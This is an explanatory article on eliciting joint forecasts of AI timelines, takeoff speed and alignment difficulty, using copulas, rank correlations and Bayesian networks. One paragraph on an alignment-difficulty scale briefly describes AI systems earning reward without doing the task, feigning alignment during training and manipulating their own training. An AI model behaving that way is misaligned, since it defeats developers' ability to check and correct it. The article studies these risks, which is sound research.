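# Eliciting joint beliefs about AI timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

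## What a joint belief about timelines, takeoff and alignment is

A joint belief about AI timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty is the set of probabilities one person gives to the possible combinations of when advanced AI arrives, how fast it improves after that, and how hard it is to make it do what its developers intend. Forecasters have argued about all three for years, mostly one at a time. If a survey respondent gives a 40% chance of a fast takeoff and a 50% chance that alignment is hard, the people running the survey still don't know whether the respondent expects the two to occur together. This is a serious gap because several of the outcomes people most fear require more than one of these conditions at once.

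### Timelines

An AI timeline is the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone, and a short timeline is an early date. Two people who both answer "2030" may have different milestones in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the first system with some particular capability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and the death of everyone.

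Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* also describes Legg's proposed test. The system has to pass a broad suite of such tasks, and then teams of people with access to every detail of it have to search for months without finding a weak point. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who heads the same company, expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI, Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is more demanding than Legg's minimal AGI.

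The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines some AI milestones by what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would keep it and dismiss its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a still later milestone, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The tests based on a company's choice are vivid and fairly precise, but no company may ever face the choice in that form, so someone will have to judge whether AI has reached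 the milestone.

### Takeoff

Takeoff duration is the time between two defined levels of AI capability, and a fast takeoff is a short one. In the classic version, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff runs from AGI to superintelligence. Legg has forecast the duration for a narrower range of capability. He expects full AGI, which covers exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, to follow minimal AGI by three to six years.

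In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra objects that both endpoints of the classic definition are vague, and that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without saying what it could achieve in the world. Cotra prefers to measure the speed of progress in physical technology. If, in 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, the measure is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, each calendar year then brings. Gross world product, the total output of the world economy, can serve as another measure outside the laboratory.

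AI capability and the physical world can change at different times. In Cotra's fast takeoff, AI that has fully automated AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. After that, inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. In the slow version, the feedback loop also requires automating the physical production of everything AI runs on, so signs of the change appear earlier in the outside world, but the whole takeoff still takes only years. Cotra suspects that many people who doubt the risk of extinction expect AGI soon and no takeoff at all.

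A loose definition of one quantity can also distort answers about another. Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, disproportionately have a mild version of AGI in mind, which makes the gap between AGI and superintelligence look longer. If a survey combines their answers with those of people who have a stricter idea of AGI, short timelines will appear to go with slow takeoffs, even if no respondent believes the two are linked. Answers about combinations of timelines and takeoff speed are therefore hard to interpret unless the questionnaire defines its milestones precisely.

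### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is how much work, or how great an advance, is needed to make advanced AI reliably do what its developers intend. It is the hardest of the three to measure, and it has no agreed unit. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has drawn it as a spectrum from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an open problem in computer science) as markers in between.

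*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands Olah's spectrum into a ten-step scale. A sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, describes how the problems change as difficulty increases. At low levels, the problem is simple misalignment of goals, such as when a system earns its reward without doing the task. Higher levels involve deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while holding other aims, and gradient hacking, in which it manipulates its own training. With each step, it becomes harder to check whether a system is aligned, and capability research overlaps less with alignment research.

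These scales only rank difficulties, so they show that level 8 is harder than level 4 but not how much harder. A forecast of difficulty also can't be checked against a calendar date, as a timeline forecast can. The sequel gives examples of what people should expect to observe at different levels, which provides some way to show that a forecast was wrong. The question must also specify the system to be aligned, since aligning an Automated Coder could be far easier than aligning a superintelligence.

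The difficulty of alignment is separate from the outcome. Developers could fail at an easy problem through haste, or avoid disaster on a hard one by holding their systems back until they had solved it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of disaster is not fixed, and that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. The answer to a question about the probability of catastrophe therefore depends on effort, time and law as well as difficulty. For the same reason, someone could agree with Lifland and colleagues that companies are "not on track to align" a Superhuman AI Researcher and still think the problem only moderately hard.

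### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

A marginal forecast is a forecast of a single quantity, and most public forecasts are of this kind. Legg, for example, puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder. In November 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Some forecasters publish a spread of dates. In August, Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070, while Daniel Kokotajlo's were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. None of these forecasts addresses whether an early date would come with a hard alignment problem.

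A conditional probability is the probability that one thing is true given that another is. Strictly, the AI Futures dates are conditional too. The August forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Getting a date without that condition also requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and when the milestone would arrive if one happened.

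A joint probability is the probability that two or more things are all true. Write F for a fast takeoff, H for hard alignment, and P(H | F) for the probability of hard alignment supposing a fast takeoff. Then

P(F and H) = P(F) × P(H | F).

F and H are independent for a person if learning one would not change that person's probability for the other. P(H | F) then equals P(H), and the joint probability is the product of the two marginals. Independence is a substantive claim about how F and H are related, but people can easily make it by accident when they multiply the two marginals because they have no other number to use.

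How far do the marginals alone pin down the joint probability? Two things together can never be likelier than either of them separately, so the joint probability is at most the smaller marginal. The probability that at least one of them holds is P(F) + P(H) − P(F and H), and this cannot exceed 1, so the joint probability is at least P(F) + P(H) − 1, or zero if that number is negative. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

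max(0, P(F) + P(H) − 1) ≤ P(F and H) ≤ min(P(F), P(H)).

The range between these limits is often wide. With Legg's 50% for minimal AGI by 2028 and an invented 70% chance that alignment is hard, the chance of both can be anything from 20% to 50%. The range becomes narrow only when one of the marginals is close to 0 or 1. With three yes-or-no events, the marginals leave more undetermined. There are eight combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so a full joint belief takes seven numbers, and the marginals supply only three.

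### What the missing number can do

Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.4 and hard alignment a probability of 0.5. The probability of both can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. Suppose they also put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, 15% if only one of these holds, and 2% if neither does. These figures are invented. The table shows three joint beliefs consistent with the same two marginal probabilities.

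| | Never together | Independent | Fast only if hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and hard | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fast, not hard | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hard, not fast | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| P(hard, supposing fast) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total risk of catastrophe | 13.7% | 20.1% | 26.5% |

For the middle column, the sum is 0.2 × 60% + 0.5 × 15% + 0.3 × 2% = 20.1%. The total nearly doubles from the left column to the right, though the person's answers to the two separate questions stay the same. If the person kept assuming independence, they would have to raise the probability of hard alignment from 50% to about 75% to increase the total from 20.1% to 26.5%, which most forecasters would regard as a large change of mind.

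The effect depends on the two conditions together adding more risk than the sum of what each adds alone. Here, fast takeoff and hard alignment each add 13 percentage points to the 2% baseline on their own, but together they add 58. If they added only 26, making the risk 28% when both hold, the total would be 13.7% in all three columns, regardless of the joint belief. So asking people about combinations is worthwhile only if they think the conditions make each other worse, and they need to be asked about that too.

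### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei's November essay proposes a law whose value depends on a joint belief. The law concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to enhance later ones until a waiting period had passed. The wait would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Safety and security staff may use the new model in the meantime, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

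The wait is meant to slow capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", as Amodei (2026) put it in the earlier September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. Waiting 60 to 90 days per generation would add roughly 12 to 18 months. That is an upper limit, because researchers would keep working with older models during each wait. An extra 12 to 18 months would triple or quadruple the time available in a six-month takeoff and lengthen a ten-year takeoff by 10 to 15%.

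The value of those months depends on alignment difficulty. If today's methods are nearly enough, developers need few of them. If alignment is near the impossible end of Olah's spectrum, another year may make no difference, and Häggström's case for stopping looks much stronger than Amodei's for waiting. Waiting helps most if takeoff is fast and alignment is hard but solvable with another year's work.

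Suppose waiting cuts the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 45% if takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and changes nothing otherwise. Using the invented figures, waiting then lowers total risk by 0, 3 and 6 percentage points in the table's three columns, respectively. Waiting also has drawbacks. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lawmaker judged the drawbacks to be as bad as 2 percentage points of added risk, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of hard alignment given a fast takeoff were above one in three. The lawmaker couldn't work out that chance from the marginals alone.

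Timelines matter because the wait would require a law, and Congress has not passed one. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down, and Mowshowitz puts the chance a little under 50%. If the law has an even chance of coming into force in time, and the timeline is independent of takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, the expected benefit in the middle column of the table falls from 3 points to 1.5. But if a fast takeoff with hard alignment would happen only on a short timeline, the benefit is zero, because the law would arrive too late in the cases it was meant for. Someone who believes this has reason to care more about measures companies can adopt now, without a law.

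## How dependence is measured and turned into a joint distribution

Calling a takeoff "fast" or "not fast" loses much of what a forecaster believes, since two weeks and eleven months might both count as fast. But a questionnaire that uses actual dates and durations has far too many combinations for anyone to assign a probability to each. Analysts instead ask for each marginal distribution, and then for one number per pair of quantities that measures how strongly the two are related. They fill in the rest with a mathematical assumption, which may have little effect near the middle of the distributions but a large effect on the probability of two extremes occurring together.

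### Rank correlation

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line. It is the average product of their differences from their means, divided by both standard deviations. It can change when a quantity is rescaled nonlinearly. *An Introduction to Copulas* (Müller, 2026) gives the example of a normally distributed X and its cube. A larger X always means a larger cube, so the dependence is perfect, but Pearson's correlation is only about 0.77.

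The choice of correlation measure matters for AI forecasts because the scale is often arbitrary. For example, an analyst could record takeoff duration in months or as the logarithm of months. Timelines can also have very long tails, as Lifland's timeline for the Automated Coder does, so a few very late dates would dominate a Pearson correlation. On the ten-step scale of alignment difficulty, Pearson's correlation would treat every step as the same size, though the scale only ranks difficulties.

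Rank correlations use only the order of the values. For Spearman's correlation, the analyst replaces each value with its percentile in that variable's distribution and takes Pearson's correlation of the percentiles. Kendall's correlation compares two futures drawn independently from one person's joint distribution. The pair is concordant if the future with the later AI date also has the longer takeoff, and discordant if it has the shorter one. Kendall's correlation is the probability of a concordant pair minus the probability of a discordant pair.

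Changing a variable's scale without changing the order of its values preserves every value's percentile and every concordant pair, so both rank correlations stay the same. In Müller's example, both equal exactly 1. Reversing a scale flips their sign, which is easy to get wrong here because a fast takeoff has a short duration. Believing that early AI goes with a fast takeoff implies a positive correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration, while believing that a fast takeoff goes with hard alignment implies a negative correlation between takeoff duration and alignment difficulty.

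### Concordance and quadrant questions

Most people can't state a Kendall correlation directly, but they can estimate the concordance probability P, and the correlation is 2P − 1. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) illustrates P with height and weight: if you pick two men at random and A weighs less than B, what is the probability that A is also shorter? For a single population of endangered tree frogs, the respondent has to imagine a second, independent population with its own size and temperature. Clemen and Reilly think the method may be less useful for one-time events like this. Takeoff is also a one-time event, so a respondent would have to imagine two separate futures and compare them.

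The quadrant probability is the chance that two quantities are both above or both below their medians. An expert needs to imagine only one future to estimate it. In *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, a review of how analysts elicit dependence, Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) conclude that the measure deserves more attention, though experimental results conflict on which kinds of question people answer best.

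The quadrant question can also be asked conditionally: if Y is above its median, what is the chance that X is too? The two questions have the same answer because each quantity has half its probability above its median, which makes "both above" and "both below" equally likely. An answer of 50% means X and Y have no tendency to fall on the same side of their medians. Doubling the answer and subtracting 1 gives Blomqvist's beta, which runs from −1 to 1 like a correlation.

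### Sklar's theorem

A copula is a joint distribution of percentiles. Write G_X(x) for the probability that X is at most x, and G_Y(y) for the same thing with Y. These functions turn values into percentiles, expressed as fractions between 0 and 1. The copula C(u, v) is then the probability that X is at or below percentile u and Y is at or below percentile v. By Sklar's theorem, proved in 1959, every joint distribution J has the form

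J(x, y) = C(G_X(x), G_Y(y)).

Under Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula that joins them. If the marginals are continuous, only one copula fits. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. This makes the theorem useful for elicitation, because an analyst can ask about two marginals and their dependence separately without any risk that the answers contradict each other.

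Independence corresponds to the copula uv. The two extreme copulas, min(u, v) and max(0, u + v − 1), are the Fréchet bounds again. If u is the cumulative probability of takeoff speeds, starting from the fastest, and v is the cumulative probability of alignment difficulties, starting from the hardest, then u = 0.4 and v = 0.5 give the three joint probabilities in the earlier table.

Analysts need something between these extremes. The usual choice is the normal copula, which has the pattern of dependence of two normally distributed quantities but works with marginals of any shape:

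C(u, v) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v); r).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable, and Φ₂ is the joint distribution of two such variables with Pearson correlation r, which is the only value the analyst still has to find.

### From a 70% answer to a joint distribution

Suppose a respondent gives a 70% chance that X is above its median when Y is. Y is above its median half the time, so the chance that both are above is 0.35. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the formula for this probability under the normal copula, which Stieltjes already knew in 1889:

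1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π = 0.35.

It follows that arcsin(r) = 0.2π, so r = sin(0.2π), or about 0.59. Kendall's correlation is (2/π) arcsin(r) = 0.40, and Spearman's is (6/π) arcsin(r/2), or about 0.57. All three numbers describe the same belief, so a survey that reports "a correlation of 0.4" should specify which kind.

| Chance that X is above its median when Y is | Pearson (r) | Kendall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
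| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The Pearson column gives correlations between the normal variables behind the copula. Pearson's correlation between the actual dates and durations would also depend on their marginals.

The conversion relies heavily on the normal copula. *Relation between Blomqvist's beta and other measures of concordance of copulas* (2019) gives the limits on Kendall's correlation without that assumption. If beta is t, the correlation can lie anywhere from (1 + t)²/4 − 1 to 1 − (1 − t)²/4. A 70% answer makes t equal to 0.4, so the range is −0.51 to 0.91, and the answer alone doesn't determine whether the correlation is positive. The distributions at the ends of that range are contrived, and few people would recognise them as their own beliefs, but an analyst who reports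 0.40 has still added an assumption.

To see how the joint distribution comes together, take a respondent who shares Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder, with its 10th percentile in June 2027 and its median in January 2030. For takeoff duration, use invented figures: a 10% chance of less than six months, 50% of less than two years and 90% of less than ten years. The respondent also gives a 70% chance that takeoff lasts more than two years if the Automated Coder arrives after January 2030. Clemen and Reilly describe a simulation method that, for two quantities, works like this:

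1. Fit a smooth curve through each set of percentiles, to give two complete marginals.
2. Draw a number Z₁ from the standard normal distribution, say −1.28.
3. Draw a second, independent number E, say −0.65, and calculate Z₂ = 0.588 × Z₁ + 0.809 × E, which here is also −1.28. These weights give Z₂ a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.59 with Z₁.
4. Convert both numbers to percentiles. A value of −1.28 is the 10th percentile.
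5. Read the 10th percentile off each marginal. In this simulated future, the Automated Coder arrives in June 2027 and takeoff lasts six months.

After 10,000 such draws, the analyst can estimate the probability of any combination by counting how often it occurs. The analyst can also use the model to work out what the respondent should believe after learning one of the quantities. For example, if the Automated Coder arrives in June 2027, the median takeoff duration falls to what had been its 23rd percentile. Showing respondents results like this gives them a chance to object.

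The same 70% answer can also supply the joint probability missing from the earlier catastrophe example. Suppose the respondent gives a 70% chance that alignment is harder than their median estimate if takeoff is faster than their median estimate. The normal copula then gives about a 30% chance of both fast takeoff and hard alignment, compared with 20% under independence. The chance of hard alignment given a fast takeoff is 74%, a little above the respondent's answer, because "fast" in the example means the fastest 40% of takeoffs, while the respondent's answer was about the fastest half. With the same invented risks as before, the total chance of catastrophe rises from 20.1% to 23.2%.

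### Three correlations have to fit together

With three quantities, the answers can contradict one another. If the Pearson correlation between X and Y is a, and between Y and Z is b, then the correlation c between X and Z must satisfy

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The proof in *when is correlation transitive* splits X into a part that is linear in Y and a remainder uncorrelated with Y, and splits Z the same way. If a is the correlation between X and Y, and b is the correlation between Y and Z, then the correlation between X and Z is ab + r√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), where r is the correlation between the two remainders and can be anything from −1 to 1.

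If a and b are both 0.8, the limits are 0.64 − 0.36 and 0.64 + 0.36, so the third correlation must be at least 0.28. If they are both 0.5, it can be anything from −0.5 to 1. When a and b are equal, the third is certain to be positive only if they exceed about 0.71. So someone who thinks that early AI tends to bring a fast takeoff, and that a fast takeoff tends to go with hard alignment, needn't think that early AI tends to go with hard alignment. Unless both links are strong, they can consistently think the opposite.

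Median questions allow a simpler check. Suppose a respondent answers 80% for X and Y and 80% for Y and Z. X and Z can fall on opposite sides of their medians only if X and Y do or Y and Z do, which has at most a 20% + 20% = 40% chance, so the third answer must be at least 60%. In general, three answers are consistent if each is at least the sum of the other two minus 100%, and all three add up to at least 100%. With three quantities, answers that exceed all these minimums always give a workable normal copula. For larger numbers of 50/50 events, *An Explicit Formula for Vertex Enumeration in the CUT(n) Polytope* (2025) describes the possible answers using a geometric solid called the cut polytope.

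*Compatibility and attainability of matrices of correlation-based measures of concordance* (2018) shows that a set of Kendall correlations is possible only if the same values could be Pearson correlations between 50/50 events. This condition is stricter than the one for Pearson correlations in general. If two of the Kendall correlations among three variables are 0.8, the third must be at least 0.6. An analyst who instead applied the Pearson minimum of 0.28 would accept impossible answers.

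Clemen and Reilly tested how often ordinary errors in correlations lead to contradictions, using a hypothetical airline deciding whether to buy a used aircraft. Their model had four uncertain quantities with four non-zero correlations, and they raised or lowered each correlation by 0.25, about the average error in a small experiment they had run. Of the 81 resulting sets of correlations, five were impossible. The rest mostly gave similar results. In half of the cases, expected profit stayed within 7% of its original value and the standard deviation of profit within 13%. This is reassuring for decisions that depend on an average, but less so for AI risk if most of the danger comes from one unlikely combination.

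### What one correlation leaves out

Two joint beliefs can share the same marginals and rank correlation but differ greatly at the extremes. Tail dependence is the chance that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, in the limit of ever more extreme values. Under the normal copula it is zero for any r below 1. The Gumbel copula, a common alternative, has tail dependence at the upper end. Müller compares the two at a Kendall correlation of 0.59, where the Gumbel's upper tail dependence is 0.67.

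The same comparison works for the respondent who answered 70%. The Gumbel copula is

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)),

and its Kendall correlation is 1 − 1/θ, so setting θ to 5/3 gives 0.40. The table shows the chance that X is above a given percentile if Y is above the same percentile.

| Percentile | Independent | Normal copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 50% | 70% | 70% |
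| 90th | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| 99th | 1% | 18% | 49% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 48% |

An answer to the median question fits both the normal and Gumbel copulas, but at the 99th percentile a joint extreme is nearly three times as likely under the Gumbel. This difference proved costly for banks and rating agencies in 2008. According to Müller, they had used the normal copula to assess bundles of mortgages, and when house prices fell across the United States, their models severely understated how many loans would default together.

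Nobody has data that could show which copula suits takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, so the choice has to rest on the respondent's beliefs. A person who thinks a single discovery could make takeoff extremely fast and alignment extremely hard should probably reject the normal copula. It would help to ask a second question about the chance that alignment is among the hardest tenth of the possibilities the respondent considers, if takeoff is among the fastest tenth. An answer near 38% fits the normal copula, and one near 52% fits the Gumbel. Werner and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which the analyst asks about several percentiles and compares the answers with the curves of candidate copulas. They also warn that experts find tail questions harder. To use the Gumbel copula here, the analyst must put fast takeoff and hard alignment at the upper end of their scales, because it has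 no tail dependence at the lower end. The chance that one variable is in its lowest tenth if the other is in its own lowest tenth is 31%, less than under the normal copula.

A correlation can also miss dependence altogether. Someone might expect a slow takeoff if AI arrives very early, because there will be too few chips, or very late, because that would suggest progress is hard, but a fast takeoff if it arrives in between. Learning the date would greatly change this person's takeoff forecast, but all the correlations could be close to zero and the median answer close to 50%. As Clemen and Reilly note, a method based on pairwise rank correlations can't represent a U-shaped relationship like this one, although transforming one of the variables may solve the problem. For example, the analyst could replace the date with its distance from the middle of the respondent's range.

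With three quantities, pairwise answers also leave open the chance that all three are above their medians. Suppose all three median answers are 70%. The chance that all three quantities fall on the same side of their medians is then 55%, whatever the copula, but the chance that all three are above could be anywhere from 20% to 35%. The normal copula splits the 55% equally between "all above" and "all below", giving 27.5% each, which agrees with the formula for three normal variables in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010). If the feared outcome needs all three conditions at once, it is worth asking about that combination directly.

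### Bayesian networks

The other main way to build a joint distribution is a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each quantity and arrows from some nodes to others. The arrows may not form a loop. A node with no incoming arrows needs an ordinary marginal distribution. Every other node needs a probability distribution for each combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying these together gives the joint distribution. With E for early AI, F for a fast takeoff and H for hard alignment, and arrows from E to F and from both to H,

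P(E, F, H) = P(E) × P(F | E) × P(H | E, F).

This takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 answers, so it saves none. Leaving out arrows reduces the number. If a respondent thinks the arrival date has no bearing on alignment difficulty once they know the takeoff speed, the arrow from E to H disappears and five answers are enough.

A network can also include the reason two quantities are correlated. Suppose a respondent gives a 50% chance to a discovery, K, that would make AI much more capable and much harder to understand. They put the chance of a fast takeoff at 60% with K and 20% without it, and the chance of hard alignment at 80% with K and 20% without it. They also think fast takeoff and hard alignment have no other connection. These invented figures give the same marginals as before, 40% for fast takeoff and 50% for hard alignment. The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.26, compared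 with 0.20 under independence, and the respondent didn't have to estimate it directly.

The number of answers each method needs depends on how many quantities there are, how finely the questionnaire divides them, and how many arrows the respondent can leave out.

| | Network with every possible arrow | Network with one common cause | Normal copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes-or-no quantities | 7 | 5 | 6 |
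| 3 quantities with 5 levels each | 124 | 44 | 15 |
| 10 yes-or-no quantities | 1,023 | 19 | 55 |

In the middle column, one quantity is the common cause of all the others. For three yes-or-no events, the copula needs only one fewer answer than the full network, which hardly justifies its extra assumptions. The reduction is much larger when each quantity has several levels. In *Modeling correlated discrete uncertainties in event trees with copulas*, Wang, Dyer and Butler (2015) extended the copula method to such quantities and found that it needs significantly fewer probability assessments than asking for conditional probabilities directly.

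One shortcut for networks is a rule called noisy-OR, under which each cause can produce the effect independently of the others. For each cause, the respondent estimates how likely the effect is when only that cause is present. Ten yes-or-no causes then require ten answers instead of the 1,024 needed for a full table. But the rule fits the catastrophe example poorly, because it cannot represent causes that make each other worse.

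A full network can represent U-shaped relationships and three-way effects because respondents give a separate answer for each combination of parent values. But it usually requires a few coarse categories, so two weeks and eleven months again both count as "fast". Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid, the non-parametric Bayesian network, that keeps the arrows but attaches rank correlations to them instead of using tables, so the quantities can stay continuous. For a node with two parents, the analyst first asks how likely the node is to be above its median if one parent is above its own, and then how likely if both are. The first answer limits the possible values of the second, so the analyst has to calculate the permitted range during the conversation, and respondents may find that range hard to understand.

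## Arguments that the three quantities are linked

Respondents need a reason to think two quantities are related before they answer 70% to a median question or draw an arrow in a Bayesian network. Writers on AI risk have offered reasons for every pair of the three. They disagree about whether earlier AGI makes a fast takeoff more or less likely, partly because they hold different things fixed when they imagine AGI arriving earlier.

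### Altman's two-by-two

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sorted possible futures by whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations (quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*). A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. Short timelines would make coordination easier, and would make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

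Altman's passage combines a preference with a forecast. These are separate, because someone can consider a quadrant the safest but very unlikely. The forecast is that an earlier AGI tends to lead to a slower takeoff, meaning that arrival date and takeoff duration are negatively correlated.

According to the compute argument, chips get cheaper and more plentiful whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI. If AGI comes late, its developers can immediately run many copies or a much larger version, so takeoff is fast. If it comes early, the first AGI needs nearly all the computing power its developers can gather, and further progress has to wait for new chips. The idea predates OpenAI and appears in a 2010 blog post, "Why early singularities are softer", which the short reference entry *AI Takeoff* links to.

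*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs Altman's case in more detail, though its two writers don't fully accept it. They add the premises that in 2023 there were only a handful of frontier companies, all Western, that most acknowledged the risks, and that training took so much computing power that outsiders could tell who was doing it. If these advantages erode over time, companies will find it easier to slow down together in an early takeoff than in a late one.

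One reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff. The coordination premise gained a little support in 2026, when Anthropic delayed a training run and Amodei asked for a compulsory wait between models, though the wait is still only a proposal.

### Two meanings of "overhang"

Another reader thought Altman had the compute argument backwards, and that short timelines mean a large overhang and a fast takeoff. Developers in 2023 could still have raised their spending many times over, so if AGI had arrived soon, they could have scaled it up at once.

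Altman uses "overhang" to mean computing power that builds up while AI research lags behind hardware, but the objector uses it to mean the room for scaling up that remains when someone discovers how to build AGI. The table uses invented figures to show how both can be right. In this example, the largest system anyone could assemble has 100 units of computing power now and will have 10,000 in ten years.

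| | Units AGI needs | Largest possible system when AGI arrives | Room to scale up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy and arrives now | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| AGI is hard and arrives in ten years | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| AGI is easy, but developers stop work for ten years | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 times |

Altman's argument compares the first row with the third. The technology is the same in both, but a ten-year halt makes the overhang 100 times as large. The objector compares the first row with the second, where AGI comes later because it needs more computing power, and the overhang disappears. AGI is ten years later in both comparisons, but they give opposite signs for the relationship between the delay and the overhang.

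A forecaster who learns only that AGI arrived early has mainly learned that it was easier to build than expected, so the objector's comparison is closer to what they need. Someone deciding whether to halt research needs Altman's comparison instead. A survey answer about takeoff "if AGI arrives by 2030" therefore doesn't show what the respondent thinks a halt would do.

OpenAI's own conduct fits the overhang argument badly. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) criticised Altman for raising money to make more AI chips, and its writer later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Some readers concluded that the argument was a rationalisation. Altman's motives don't affect whether the argument is sound, but the building boom weakens its main premise, because an AGI built in the next few years will arrive when far more chips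 exist than in 2023. Most of those chips won't be idle, but their owners could switch them to running AGI.

Altman has also changed his forecast. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he called AGI "pretty close" and predicted "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". That puts him in the short-timelines, fast-takeoff quadrant. His new forecast is consistent with the link he proposed, since he could still believe that a later AGI would have brought an even faster takeoff.

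### Slow takeoffs and long timelines

Ajeya Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably also means a longer wait for full automation of science. Cotra says this in a footnote in Planned Obsolescence, where the graphs start both the fast and the slow takeoff from that milestone in mid-2028 so that readers can compare the speeds.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons for the same view. It compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and projects a slower takeoff the later that happens.

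There are two reasons to expect a faster takeoff if AGI arrives sooner. First, AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Software improves fastest, and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early takeoff is likely to be driven by software improvements and move quickly. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, AGI will take longer to reach and progress after it will also be slower. In this second case, the difficulty of improving AI affects both timelines and takeoff speed, and neither influences the other.

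The weak point is the assumption that progress which was hard before AGI stays hard afterwards. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will never reach superintelligence, but that a new paradigm closer to the human brain's learning algorithm will, in perhaps 5 to 25 years. Once this new kind of AI did anything impressive, Byrnes thinks superintelligence would follow within two years, and possibly within a week, with 0 to 30 person-years of research in between. In *AI 2027*, the same gap takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also expects training to need about a thousandth of the computing power that language models used in 2022, so the data centres built for language models would become an enormous overhang in Altman's sense.

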